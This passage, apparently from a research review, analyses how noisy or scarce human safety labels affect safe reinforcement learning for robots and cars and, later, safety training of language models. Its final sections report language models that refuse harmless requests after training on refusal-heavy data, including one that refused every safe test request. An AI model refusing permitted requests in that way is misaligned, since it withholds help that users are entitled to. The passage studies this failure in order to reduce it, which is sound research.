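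Missed hazards are corrected only if the robot enters them and someone is still labelling. Even then, the correction may fail if a person caused the original error. Under RLSF, people label only trajectories with enough unfamiliar states. A state that someone has mistakenly labelled safe counts as familiar, so the robot can keep returning to it without triggering a request for a new label.

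## How much harm do wrong labels near the boundary do?

People are least reliable at the edge of a hazard, so a designer should expect most wrong labels there. When Luan and colleagues simulated such errors for COLLIE, coverage fell by 19 per cent on one task and stayed the same on another. These results support a narrower claim than their description of the method as robust to noisy labels, because only a few per cent of the labels were wrong and all the added errors lay within 1 unit of the boundary.

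### Random labels in a narrow band

The simulated labeller in this experiment works as usual except in a band of width R around the safety boundary, where it picks "neutral" or "bad" at random and so is wrong about half the time. The table shows safe state coverage over five runs.

| Width of the band (R) | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1333 ± 129 | 362 ± 95 |
| 0.5 | 1185 ± 125 | 369 ± 52 |
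| 1 | 1084 ± 136 | 361 ± 44 |

On Ant North, the widest band lowers coverage by 249 points. That is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But COLLIE still keeps 91 per cent of its advantage over METRA, which uses no labels and scores −1426 on this task. The runs also stay about as consistent as before, whereas halving the number of labels gave a similar average (1036) but a standard deviation of 592.

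On Ant Range the averages barely differ, but five runs per setting are too few to rule out harm from the noise. A 19 per cent loss, as on Ant North, would be 68 points here, and the standard error of the difference is 47, so an experiment of this size would often miss such a loss.

COLLIE's coverage on Ant Range is also low even with correct labels, at 58 per cent of the 621 achieved with ideal guidance, compared with 97 per cent on Ant North. If 40 correct labels already leave the boundary badly placed, a few wrong ones near it may make little difference.

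### How many labels were wrong?

The safe area in Ant Range is a disc of radius 20. Its edge is about 126 units long, so a band 1 unit wide has a tenth of the disc's area. The paper doesn't say whether R is the full width of the band or the distance it extends on each side. If it is the distance on each side, the band is twice as large.

The share of wrong labels is much smaller than a tenth, because the robot spends little of each run in the band. On Ant North, the safe cells that COLLIE visits would fill a wedge about 42 units long, so the robot can probably walk about that far in 200 steps. If it walks straight out from its start on Ant Range, it crosses the edge once and spends about 1 of those 42 units in the band. Labels on randomly picked segments would then be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, or 2 per cent with the wider band. On Ant North the figure is roughly 2 to 4 per cent,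 because the robot starts where the two boundary lines meet and some of its routes run alongside them. These are rough estimates, because COLLIE doesn't pick its segments at random.

These errors lowered coverage on Ant North to about the level of 20 correct labels, although that comparison is uncertain because the runs with 20 labels varied so much. If only the number of errors mattered, the loss should have been much smaller, because by the earlier rule for uniform noise, 40 labels with 4 per cent errors are worth about 34 correct ones.

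The noise also seems to have changed the robot's behaviour outside the band. On Ant North the band contains about 84 cells, or 168 if it is twice as wide. Each cell can lower coverage by at most one point, if the robot stops visiting a safe cell or starts visiting an unsafe one. The measured drop was 249, which is larger than both totals, though its standard error is 84.

### More caution or more danger?

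Even at R = 0, many labels near the boundary are wrong, because one bad state causes the whole segment to be labeled bad. At the pace estimated above, the robot walks about 4 units in a 20-step segment, so false alarms can extend about 4 units into the safe area without any added noise. The added noise extends at most 1 unit.

The noise could also add missed hazards, which the segment rule never produces. The paper doesn't explain how it combined the labeller's judgments of segments with noise that applies to states, so it is unclear whether the noise added any.

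Suppose the program draws the random state labels first and then applies the segment rule. A segment on the safe side with five states in the band stays neutral only if all five draws are neutral, a 1 in 32 chance. A segment that goes past the band into the unsafe region contains bad states there, so it is always labelled bad. Nearly all the errors are then false alarms, which make the robot too cautious and reduce its coverage.

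The program could instead apply the segment rule first and randomise the states in the band afterwards. Half of the false alarms in the band would become correct labels, but half of the unsafe states there would become missed hazards. A segment that crosses the boundary would have neutral and bad labels side by side. The weight w is about 0.5 where both kinds are equally close and there are no good labels, as on this task. Unsafe ground that previously had a weight close to zero would earn the robot about half the full reward, which would encourage it to cross the boundary.

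The coverage score can't show whether a robot scored lower because it visited fewer safe cells or more unsafe ones. With correct labels, COLLIE visits roughly 1,377 safe cells and 44 unsafe ones on Ant North. A score of 1,084 could mean that the robot visited about 250 fewer safe cells and no additional unsafe ones, or that it visited just as many safe cells but nearly 300 unsafe ones. Luan and colleagues don't report a safe state ratio for the noisy runs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the wrong labels made the robot less safe.

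### Errors at the edge and errors further away

When labels are sparse, a correct label very close to the boundary does about as much harm as a wrong one. For example, a straight boundary might have a correct neutral label 6 units inside the safe area and a correct bad label 6 units outside it, assuming that latent distance matches distance on the floor. A person then labels a state 0.4 units inside the safe area.

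If they correctly call it neutral, the inferred boundary lies halfway between this state and the bad label, 2.8 units too far out. If they wrongly call it bad, the inferred boundary is 3.2 units too far in. Either answer misclassifies a strip about 3 units wide, so the effect on coverage is similar. The correct answer is less safe here, because the robot treats 2.8 units of unsafe ground as safe.

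An error further from the boundary does more damage. Suppose the person labels the state at 0.4 units correctly but labels the state 6 units outside the boundary as neutral, and the next state labelled bad is 12 units outside. The inferred boundary then lies 9 units too far out, so the strip of unsafe ground that counts as safe is three times as wide. COLLIE's noise experiment includes no errors like this. With plenty of labels and majority voting, an isolated error far from the boundary does less damage than one near it, because correct neighbouring labels outvote it.

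Luan and colleagues also didn't try wider bands, errors that mostly run in one direction, or noise combined with a budget of only 10 labels. They didn't test DoDont* or any other method on the noisy labels, so it is unclear whether a trained classifier would have done better or worse. Ant Hole would have been a harder test than either of their tasks. Its four rims have a total length of about 302 units, and noise within half a unit of each rim would cover almost a quarter of every gap between neighbouring holes.

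They did test a wider blur on Ant Range, but they applied it to the robot's observations, multiplying each number in the state by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The edge of the disc is 15 to 25 units from the robot's starting point, so the robot's position readings there would typically be off by 1.5 to 2.5 units. Coverage fell from 362 to 321, which is within the variation between runs. This is some evidence that COLLIE tolerates blurred positions, but little evidence about how it handles wrong labels, since the labeller may still have judged the true states.

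### Errors spread at random

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with errors that could occur anywhere, flipping each label between acceptable and unacceptable with a probability of 5, 10 or 20 per cent. The errors affected both the network's pre-training data and the 1,000 trajectories labelled during each run. The table gives the average cost over eight runs, with a limit of 25. In the last two tasks, a robot or a car has to travel between two boundary lines.

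| Verdicts flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 ± 4.7 | 18.0 ± 4.7 | 23.0 ± 4.0 | 21.4 ± 4.8 |
| 5% | 15.9 ± 7.8 | 33.9 ± 20.6 | 21.0 ± 4.0 | 17.8 ± 3.1 |
| 10% | 24.4 ± 14.1 | 27.3 ± 29.2 | 18.8 ± 8.4 | 11.7 ± 6.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 ± 18.9 | 49.0 ± 55.2 | 25.8 ± 15.0 | 27.4 ± 35.7 |

The paper describes TraCeS as robust up to 10 per cent noise, with costs near or below the limit on all four tasks. This overstates how well it does on Hopper, where the average cost is already 36 per cent over the limit when 5 per cent of verdicts are wrong. Hopper runs vary so much that this excess could be chance, but the average is also over the limit at the higher noise rates. With 20 per cent noise, only Ant is still within the limit.

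Some runs were also much worse than the averages. Costs can't be negative, so an average of 49.0 with a standard deviation of 55.2 means that at least one of the eight Hopper runs had a cost of 100 or more, four times the limit. By the same reasoning, at least one CarRun policy had a cost above 60. At 20 per cent noise, the standard deviation of the cost is roughly 4 to 12 times what it is with correct labels.

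Noise also reduces reward, by 37 per cent on AntRun and 19 per cent on CarRun at the highest noise rate. Low and colleagues attribute this to caution built into the method. TraCeS requires the geometric mean of its estimated acceptance rates to be at least 0.9. The more the estimates vary, the further their geometric mean falls below their ordinary average. For example, estimates of 0.99 and 0.81 have an average of 0.90 but a geometric mean of 0.895, so they fail the requirement. Noisy labels make the estimates vary more, which makes the requirement stricter.

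The flipped verdicts may have a more direct effect. If 20 per cent of verdicts are wrong, only 80 per cent of the verdicts on perfectly safe behaviour will be "acceptable". A network that matched these labels exactly would never estimate an acceptance rate above 0.8, so no policy could reach the required 0.9. Training would then keep raising the penalty for predicted violations, however much reward was lost. At 10 per cent noise, only a perfectly safe policy would pass. But this extra caution doesn't guarantee safety, because a network trained on wrong verdicts can also penalise the wrong behaviour. On all four tasks, average reward was lower and average cost higher at 20 per cent noise than with correct labels, although the cost on Ant hardly changed.

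Errors of this kind are also easier to average out than many human errors. On Ant and Hopper, a run of 1,000 steps gets 50 verdicts, and 5 per cent noise flips two or three of them. Violations are assumed to be permanent, so the "not violated" verdicts that usually follow a stray "violated" verdict in a safe run help the network to discount it. A person who wrongly believes that the limit is 30, however, would pass every run with a total cost between 25 and 30, and those verdicts would be consistent with one another.

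The study left out Walker2d, which may be more sensitive to errors near the limit. In a separate experiment, Low and colleagues gave correct labels every 40 steps instead of every 20, and the average cost on Walker2d rose from 22.6 to 29.6 while the reward fell by 16 per cent. They suggest that good walking policies stay close to the limit, so small mistakes about which steps caused a violation can change the policy considerably.

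### Random mistakes and close calls

*Certified Safety Curation* tested random errors and errors on difficult cases in the 1,000 comparisons that train its main filter. In one version, the researchers reversed up to 30 per cent of the comparisons at random. In the other, the simulated labeller chose the safer clip with probability σ(gap/3), where the gap is the difference between the two clips' total costs. This labeller is wrong 42 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, but only 3 per cent when it is 10. The table shows how the errors changed the filter's precision, the share of selected trajectories that are truly safe.

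| Errors | Share of comparisons wrong | Change in precision, navigation tasks | Largest loss, speed-limited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.38 (Swimmer) |
| Mostly on close calls | 5.3% to 14.6% | Within ±0.02 | −0.33 (Swimmer) |

Mistakes on close comparisons did almost no harm on the navigation tasks, but on Swimmer they did nearly as much harm as random mistakes, although at most half as many comparisons were wrong. The paper doesn't compare the two kinds of mistake at the same error rate, so the experiment can't establish which is worse overall. It shows that even a low error rate can do harm if the mistakes fall on cases that matter for the task.

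Two clips in this experiment can also be hard to rank without either being near the safety boundary. If a robot spends 12 steps among hazards in one clip and 13 in the other, both are plainly unsafe, so confusing them needn't affect where the filter separates safe behaviour from unsafe. The test also favoured the filter, because the mistakes followed the pattern its training assumes, in which people misrank two clips more often the closer their costs are.

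Random errors did more harm on Swimmer than the rule for uniform noise predicts. By that rule, 1,000 comparisons with 30 per cent errors are about as useful as 160 correct ones. Yet training on only 100 correct comparisons lowered precision by no more than 0.12 on any task, less than a third of the loss that wrong comparisons caused on Swimmer. A likely reason is overfitting, because the networks go through the comparisons 300 times in training and can learn the wrong answers along with the right ones. For this filter, a designer who suspects that many comparisons are wrong might do better to discard the doubtful ones than to keep them all.

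A little noise appeared to help on Walker2d, where precision rose from 0.834 to 0.855 when 5 per cent of the comparisons were wrong. The paper suggests that the errors corrected the filter's unreliable scores for the trajectories it ranked safest, much as Lee and Barber found that a few wrong labels can reduce a classifier's overconfidence. However, the precision of individual networks in the paper can vary by as much as 0.075 without noise, so a gain of 0.021 may be due to chance.

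These results describe the data the filter selected, and the paper reports no policy costs for the noisy comparisons. Its 200 yes-or-no labels also stayed correct, so the tests don't show what happens when people misjudge whether a trajectory exceeded the limit.

None of the three papers tests whether the trained robot enters hazards more often when wrong labels are near the boundary than when the same number are elsewhere. Small changes to COLLIE's experiment would make this comparison possible. Researchers could reverse the labels of two of the 40 segments, near the boundary in one set of runs and far from it in another, and count the unsafe cells the robot visits in each set.

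## Do real people label as the simulations assume?

Luan and colleagues guessed that people make mistakes near the safety boundary, so they used random labels in a band around it. Three small trials have since used human labellers, and in all three the agent learned something useful from them. But the labellers had a rule to apply and a boundary that was mostly easy to see. In the only trial that compared two labellers, both skipped more than a quarter of the questions.

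Almost all the other evidence on label budgets and wrong labels, including the main results for COLLIE, TraCeS and RLSF, comes from simulated labellers. Chirra and colleagues leave noisy human judgement to future work, and so does *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Low and colleagues warn that TraCeS might need recalibrating if people's standards drift, for example as operators become stricter.

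### Three trials with people

Luan et al. and Low et al. each added one human trial to a study based on simulated labels. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman et al., 2026) used only human feedback. Its clips came from a learned simulator, a network trained to imitate recorded drives, so no program could supply the correct answers.

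| Trial | Labellers | What they judged | Answers per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | Number not stated | Paths drawn on a flat map | 40 | Coverage of 361, against 362 with the simulated labeller |
| Low and colleagues | One | Whether a two-legged runner fell | 100 | No fall in 67% of test runs |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | One, then a second for comparison | Pairs of short driving clips | 500 | Car almost always stayed off the grass |

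COLLIE's labellers worked on Ant Range. They had the task description, which defines the circle the robot must stay inside, and saw the robot's path drawn as a line. Checking a drawn path against a given rule is easier than deciding from a video whether a robot is behaving dangerously.

The near-identical scores are weak evidence of how accurate these people were. Random labels in a band around the edge made no measurable difference on this task either, so people could have made similar mistakes without changing the score. Luan and colleagues don't report how often the people and the program gave the same label. With five runs of each kind, the results are also consistent with a true difference of about 90 points in either direction.

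The labels probably included few close calls. If the robot walks straight out of the circle at the pace estimated earlier, a randomly chosen segment has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of ending within half a unit of the edge, so each set of 40 labels would include about one difficult judgement.

The person in TraCeS's trial watched a simulated runner and marked a run as a violation if the runner fell within 150 steps. Low and colleagues switched off the task reward, so the agent learned only from these labels. They trained each method three times with 100 labelled runs. The same person then judged ten new runs from each trained agent without knowing which method had produced them. The runner avoided falling in 66.7 per cent of the new runs with TraCeS, 50 per cent with RLSF, and 33.3 per cent with a simpler method that is also given neither the cost nor its limit.

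Each agent had ten test runs, and only one set of scores fits the published averages and standard deviations. The three TraCeS agents stayed up in 5, 6 and 9 runs, the RLSF agents in 4, 5 and 6, and the simpler method's agents in 1, 2 and 7. The simpler method's best agent did better than two of the three TraCeS agents, so the ranking could easily change with more training runs.

The usual target for TraCeS is at least 90 per cent acceptable runs, but it reached only 67 per cent here. Low and colleagues didn't repeat the trial with 100 simulated labels, so we can't tell whether human mistakes caused the shortfall. Falls are easy to recognise, so the small number of labels may have mattered more than any errors in them. Hiding the method's name kept the annotator from favouring TraCeS, but it would not have exposed a mistaken idea of what counts as a fall, because the annotator would have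 applied the same idea when labelling and when testing.

### Asking for a reason

The driving trial had the least clear footage. In its main task, a car must follow a winding road without touching the grass or the kerb. A person first drove inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, deliberately including some unsafe driving. The program then showed pairs of 20-step clips from these drives, and the person judged whether each clip was safe. The person chose the better clip only when both were safe, and could replay the clips or skip a question.

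The method, called DROPJ, converts each answer into a target probability that the left clip is better. If only the left clip is safe, the target is 1. If both are unsafe, it is 0.5. If both are safe and the person prefers the left one, it is 0.75. The reward model, a network that scores each step of driving, then learns to match these targets using

P(left is better) = σ(R_left − R_right)

This is the usual model for comparisons, with each clip's total score R in place of its cost. A target of 0.75 is met when the left clip scores 1.1 points more than the right one. No finite gap meets a target of 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe clips. Preferences about speed therefore affect the scores less than judgements about safety do.

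Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with two versions that asked only which clip was better, one of which allowed the answer "equal". The DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than either of the others. It slowed down for bends and earned significantly less reward than the car from the version that allowed "equal". But each test compares ten drives by the best model of each method, so it shows that these particular models differ but doesn't show how much the result would vary with new labellers or new training runs.

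In another version, the person labelled single steps as "new tile" (fresh road), "road" or "grass". Giving 2,205 of these labels took about an hour, roughly as long as answering 500 questions about pairs. The car trained on them earned less reward than DROPJ's and drove on the grass more. But the method scored a new tile at +10 and a step on grass at −1, so even with perfect labels, a car could gain by cutting across the grass to reach the next piece of road. The result therefore isn't good evidence that people are worse at labelling single steps.

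In the trial, people took 7.9 seconds on average to answer a DROPJ question. At 20 steps per second, the two clips would last 2 seconds, so most of the time went on replaying, thinking and answering. At 7.9 seconds each, the 1,000 comparisons in *Certified Safety Curation* would take more than two hours, although the footage lasts 50 minutes.

### Where two people disagreed

A second person later answered the same 600 DROPJ questions. Kazantzidis and colleagues call a question critical if the car does something unsafe in at least one of the clips.

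| Type of question | Same answer | Different answers | Only one person skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (325) | 287 | 6 | 32 |
| Both clips safe (103) | 75 | 22 | 6 |

Both people skipped the remaining 172 questions. Among the questions that both answered, they disagreed on 2 per cent of the critical ones and 23 per cent of the others. People apparently find it much easier to agree on whether a car is on the grass than on which of two safe cars drives better.

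The 2 per cent disagreement rate leaves out many of the hardest cases, because the labellers could skip any question they found unclear. On 210 of the 600 questions, or 35 per cent, at least one labeller did so. Only one labeller answered 32 of the critical questions. If the other had guessed at random on those, about half the guesses would have disagreed with the answer given, raising the disagreement rate on critical questions to nearly 7 per cent. Answers to the 172 questions that both skipped could raise it further.

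Skipping is safer than guessing, because a missing label can't put the boundary in the wrong place. But each skipped question still uses up part of the budget. If people skipped COLLIE's questions as often as each of these two did, 40 questions would produce only about 27 labels, and COLLIE was already erratic with 20. A method that asks mostly about borderline cases would probably lose even more labels.

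Most of the disagreements were consistent with boundary noise. The two people differed over cars that drove close to the grass, veered towards it and quickly recovered, or took a bend tight against the kerb. Distorted images caused other disagreements. A few of the six critical disagreements may have been oversights, which can also happen away from the boundary.

The car trained on the second person's labels never touched the grass in testing and earned about as much reward as the first person's car. Kazantzidis and colleagues noticed that it drove near the edge slightly more often. They think this was because the second person usually accepted borderline cases, while the first rejected or skipped them. So two people who understood the same instructions equally well still put the boundary in slightly different places, which probably affected how the cars drove.

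The researchers also deliberately added errors. When they changed 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ lost some reward but still kept the car almost entirely off the grass. Wrong answers to critical questions did far more damage. DROPJ withstood them to some extent up to an error rate of 10 per cent, but broke down above 15 per cent. The 2 per cent of disagreements was well below both rates, though the margin would shrink if people had to answer every question.

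### How human mistakes differ from random flips

Researchers have long known that human labellers do more than make occasional accidental errors. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes simulated labellers with several human-like habits. One makes more mistakes the closer two clips are in quality, and another reverses a fixed share of its answers. Others call similar clips equal, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning.

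Later safety experiments, including those by Low and colleagues and in *Certified Safety Curation*, have mainly used the first two habits. COLLIE's random band applies the close-call idea to a safety boundary.

The driving trial supports the close-call model more than the fixed error rate. Disagreement was 2 per cent on one kind of question and 23 per cent on another, so a single rate would be misleading. The trial also suggests that the benchmark's skipping rule is wrong for questions about safety. When both clips were plainly unsafe, people found the question easy because they could mark both as unsafe. They skipped questions because the images were distorted or the case was debatable.

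Safety labels are particularly at risk when labellers pay more attention to the end of a clip. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the first step of a 20-step clip has only 14 per cent of the weight of the last. A labeller may then judge a clip safe because the robot finishes on solid floor, even though it dips into a hole at the start. Under the strict labelling rule, accepting this clip would be a missed hazard, and RLSF's guarantee assumes that labellers never miss one.

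A similar conflict came up in the driving trial. One car might return from the grass to the road while another leaves the road for the grass. Both clips contain unsafe driving, but calling them equal would feel wrong to a person because one car is recovering and the other is getting into trouble. Kazantzidis and colleagues told labellers to skip such pairs. They didn't want to reward the first car for a clip that included driving on grass, and they thought an "equal" label could mislead the reward model. A simulated labeller that only checks for unsafe steps would label the two clips equal.

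Unclear footage can cause repeated errors. In the single-step version of the driving task, the simulator did not show the road tiles clearly, so the labeller had to infer from the accelerator and the approach of a bend whether the car had reached a new tile. If the simulator blurs the kerb in the same way every time, labellers may all misjudge it in the same direction, and two of them would then agree but both be wrong.

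None of the three trials measured fatigue, but its effect would depend on when each label is collected. Suppose a person gives 500 answers and makes 25 mistakes, all in the last 100. The error rate is 5 per cent overall but 25 per cent in the last 100 answers. DROPJ draws its pairs at random from a fixed set of drives, so the late mistakes would be spread over all kinds of driving. COLLIE and TraCeS collect labels while the agent learns, so late mistakes would fall mostly on the agent's latest behaviour. A standard that grew stricter over time would cause the same problem, because the agent could receive different labels for the same behaviour early and late in training. Adding random flips to a simulation doesn't reproduce that pattern.

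### Telling a mistake from a different standard

When two people label the same clip differently, the designer needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Someone who overlooked a wheel on the grass would probably correct the label after a second look, but someone who considers a brief touch of the kerb acceptable would give the same answer again. Showing each labeller some clips twice, several days apart, would help to distinguish mistakes from differences in standards.

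Kazantzidis and colleagues tried an automatic check on people's answers. They trained several reward models on answers they believed to be correct, then used them to predict each new answer. If a person's answer was far from the average prediction, or if the predictions varied too much, the program would prompt the person to review it. In a preliminary test with deliberately corrupted answers, the check easily found clear oversights. With stricter settings, it also caught debatable cases.

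This check can catch lapses from a person's usual standard, but not a mistaken standard. If a person first labels the kerb as safe every time, the models learn to predict that label. If the person later correctly labels the kerb as unsafe, that answer would trigger the request to look again, and they might change it to the wrong one.

In some tasks, a measurement can show whether a label is correct. The rim of COLLIE's circle is at a known distance from its centre, so a label that puts a point on the wrong side of the rim is an error. How close a car should drive to a cyclist can't be settled by measurement, and two careful people can watch the same pass and label it differently because they accept different amounts of risk.

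### Should the majority decide?

People usually justify a majority vote by assuming that labelers share a boundary between safe and unsafe and make independent mistakes in applying it, which tend to cancel out. This assumption is reasonable for hazards such as a fall or a hole in the floor. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* makes a similar assumption about larger groups. Its users want different things from a robot, such as different speeds, but all avoid the same unsafe states and actions.

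The paper proves that under this assumption everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one if the penalty for an unsafe step is large enough. If taste can add or remove at most 1 point per step, two trajectories of 20 steps can differ by at most 40 points on taste alone. A penalty above 40 therefore outweighs any difference in taste. With unlimited comparisons, a single reward model trained on everyone's answers will also rank all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones.

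People may not agree on where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. The two labellers in the driving trial differed over the edge of the road even with the same instructions, and a larger and more varied group would probably differ more. Suppose 60 per cent of people accept a certain close pass and 40 per cent consider it dangerous. A majority of five randomly chosen people will call it safe 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so 98 per cent of the time. Adding labellers makes the verdict more consistent, but 40 per cent of people still consider the pass dangerous.

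Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the *DICES* dataset to preserve disagreement among raters. More than 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset keeps their individual answers along with details such as age group and ethnicity. Researchers can therefore check whether a split verdict looks like scattered mistakes or a consistent difference between groups, which they couldn't do if the dataset stored only the most common label.

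A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons can hide a minority even without a formal vote. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* proves that if one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model will rank all trajectories exactly as that group does. The required share is

(T − 1) / (N + T)

where T is the number of trajectories. To find N, take every pair whose order people dispute, count how many trajectories the group ranks between the two, and use the smallest count. With 100 trajectories and at least 50 between each disputed pair, 66 per cent of the data is enough. If some disputed pair is adjacent in the group's ranking, the group needs 99 per cent.

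The paper uses this result to explain how a majority's goals can dominate. In a test where the majority supplied ten times as much data as everyone else, the model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe, but it gave too much reward to the majority's preferred speed or direction. The proof also applies when groups disagree about safety. If they disagree about how close a car may pass, a large enough group can impose its safety boundary.

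The paper's own solution avoids mixing everyone's goals into one reward by learning a separate skill for each kind of preference, then training a second policy to choose among the skills. This should keep the agent safe if every skill stays within the same safety boundary, because then no choice of skill leads into a hazard. But the second policy is trained only on the reward for the new task. If people disagree about safety, and the skill learned from the most permissive person is also the fastest, the reward favors choosing that skill.

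A designer could go to the other extreme and treat a state as unsafe if anyone objects. This protects the most cautious person's boundary but turns every isolated false alarm into a restriction. If each labeller wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe states, a group of five would rule out 23 per cent of them, and a group of 20 would rule out 64 per cent. Requiring two or three objections would remove most of these false alarms in a small group, but it would also overrule the only person to notice a real hazard.

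## Do the same limits appear when human feedback trains language models?

Many of the same limits appear in language models. A few hundred safety examples made one model much less harmful, and random errors in 30 per cent of the labels erased most of another's gains from safety training. Models whose safety examples mostly favoured refusals started to refuse harmless requests, much like false alarms. Boundary noise is harder to compare, since researchers have usually reversed labels at random rather than only in borderline cases.

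### From positions to texts

A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time. In the terms used for robots, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next word or fragment, and the trajectory is the finished answer. People normally judge the whole answer, so one label can cover hundreds of actions. The safety boundary separates requests the model should answer from those it should refuse. A missed hazard is a harmful answer that someone labels safe, and a false alarm can teach the model to refuse a harmless request.

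The closeness of two requests to a language model is harder to measure than the distance between two points on a floor. A question about killing weeds and one about killing a neighbour share most of their words, while two requests for help with a burglary may share none.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the labels usually train a second network that scores answers. The language model then learns from those scores, mostly on new answers that nobody has labelled. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the constrained problem from robot learning to this setting. Because a refusal can be safe but unhelpful, they collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Raters agreed somewhat more often on these separate judgements than on a single overall preference.

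Each rater first labelled an answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation, which is as strict as the rule that one unsafe state makes a segment unsafe. Raters then ranked answers to the same request by how harmful they were. Both kinds of feedback trained a cost model C:

P(answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2) = σ(C₁ − C₂)

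P(an answer is unsafe) = σ(C)

The comparisons determine the order of the answers, and the safe-or-unsafe labels fix the boundary at C = 0. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the language model was much less harmless than with a cost trained on both comparisons and labels.

They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found that too hard to enforce and limited the average cost instead. In the second and third rounds of training, they set the limit at −3 to leave a margin. As in the robot tasks, a model can meet the average limit and still give some clearly unsafe answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method isn't formally guaranteed to meet its limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen,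 Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many human queries a much stricter version would need.

The method reduced the share of answers to the test prompts that raters judged harmful from 53 per cent for the original model to 2.5 per cent after three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find requests that still produced harmful answers, and added those requests to the training set. This resembles active querying, though Dai and colleagues didn't compare it with choosing requests at random.

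The cost model classified 96 per cent of held-out answers correctly in the first round of training but only about 85 per cent in the next two. A likely reason is that the language model had stopped giving plainly harmful answers, so more of its answers were borderline.

### A few hundred examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, varied the number of safety examples used to train Meta's LLaMA model. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, rewrote them as instructions, and had another language model write safe responses, most of them refusals. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary ones and trained LLaMA to imitate them all.

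Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its responses became less harmful with only 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to improve them substantially. Its scores on general tests didn't get worse.

Each of these examples gives the model far more information than a safety label, because it shows the model what to write instead of only marking something safe or unsafe. The model had also already been trained on a vast amount of text, so it probably represented requests for help with crimes as similar to one another. A few examples could therefore affect many requests, much as COLLIE spreads 40 labels over a map made from unlabelled experience.

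The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests reworded as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house. The models trained on questions obeyed malicious instructions more often.

An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to removing labels and changing nothing else. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had experienced annotators rate four answers to each safety-related request on a scale from 1 to 7. That produced roughly 23,500 rated answers for training. They also trained a model on only 518 of them and another on no safety ratings. The table gives the results for their medium-sized models, as measured by an automatic grader. (The appendix that lists these figures appears to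 have two column headings swapped, so the table follows the order that fits the main results.)

| Rated answers | Answers with unsafe content | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| 518 | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| About 23,500 | 0.7% | 24.7% |

The first 518 ratings account for about 70 per cent of the drop in unsafe content, so returns diminish here as they did for robots. But the remaining ratings still cut unsafe content by a factor of seven, far more than chance would explain. The first 518 ratings also produced all of the needless refusals. The refusal rate was 28.5 per cent with those ratings and 24.7 per cent with 45 times as many, a difference within the margin of error, so collecting more ratings of the same kind barely helped.

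Some qualities needed the larger set of ratings. Mu and colleagues wanted refusals to be brief and free of moral judgement, and the model used this style on 94 per cent of the relevant requests when trained with all the ratings, but on only 1 per cent with 518. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of having fewer ratings, because the reinforcement learning used the full set of requests in every case.

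COLLIE's results varied much more between training runs when labels were scarce. Bianchi's and Mu's experiments don't test whether this also happens with language models. Mu and colleagues average their results over five checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved late in training. These can't show how much the results would differ in a second run with another 518 ratings.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong boundary

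Bianchi and colleagues also found needless refusals. With 2,000 safety examples, their model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts written to look dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The individual examples weren't wrong, but nearly all of them paired a dangerous request with a refusal, and few showed the model answering a harmless request that used similar words. For the robot, this would be like labelling many points inside the hole and almost none on the solid ground beside it.

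The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings refused every safe request in their test set. It also had a perfect safety score, so it would have looked ideal on a test with only dangerous requests.

They traced the problem to the answers that annotators had chosen to rate. Annotators should give refusals of safe requests low ratings, but only about a third of the safe requests had a poorly rated refusal among their four answers, while many refusals of dangerous requests were rated highly. Overall, the reward model was trained on about three times as many highly rated refusals as poorly rated ones, and it learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. Although the safety ratings made up only 1 per cent of its training data, this imbalance was enough to distort its scores.

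To reduce needless refusals, the researchers added a refusal, taken from a list of about 50, to the poorly rated answers for each safe request. The results in the table come from models trained after this change. In a blind evaluation of the largest models, the version trained on human ratings still refused 15 per cent of safe requests.

RLSF was also overcautious, but that was because its segment rule mislabeled safe states. Here the ratings were correct, and the reward model had to extrapolate to cases they left out. Neither correcting the existing ratings nor collecting more with the same gap would have helped.

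### Reversing the labels

Several recent experiments on wrong labels use direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, making it more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on about 26,900 pairs of answers that people had compared for safety. They reversed a random share of the comparisons and tested the trained models on requests from an unchanged set. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated unsafe. The untrained model scored 73.3 per cent.

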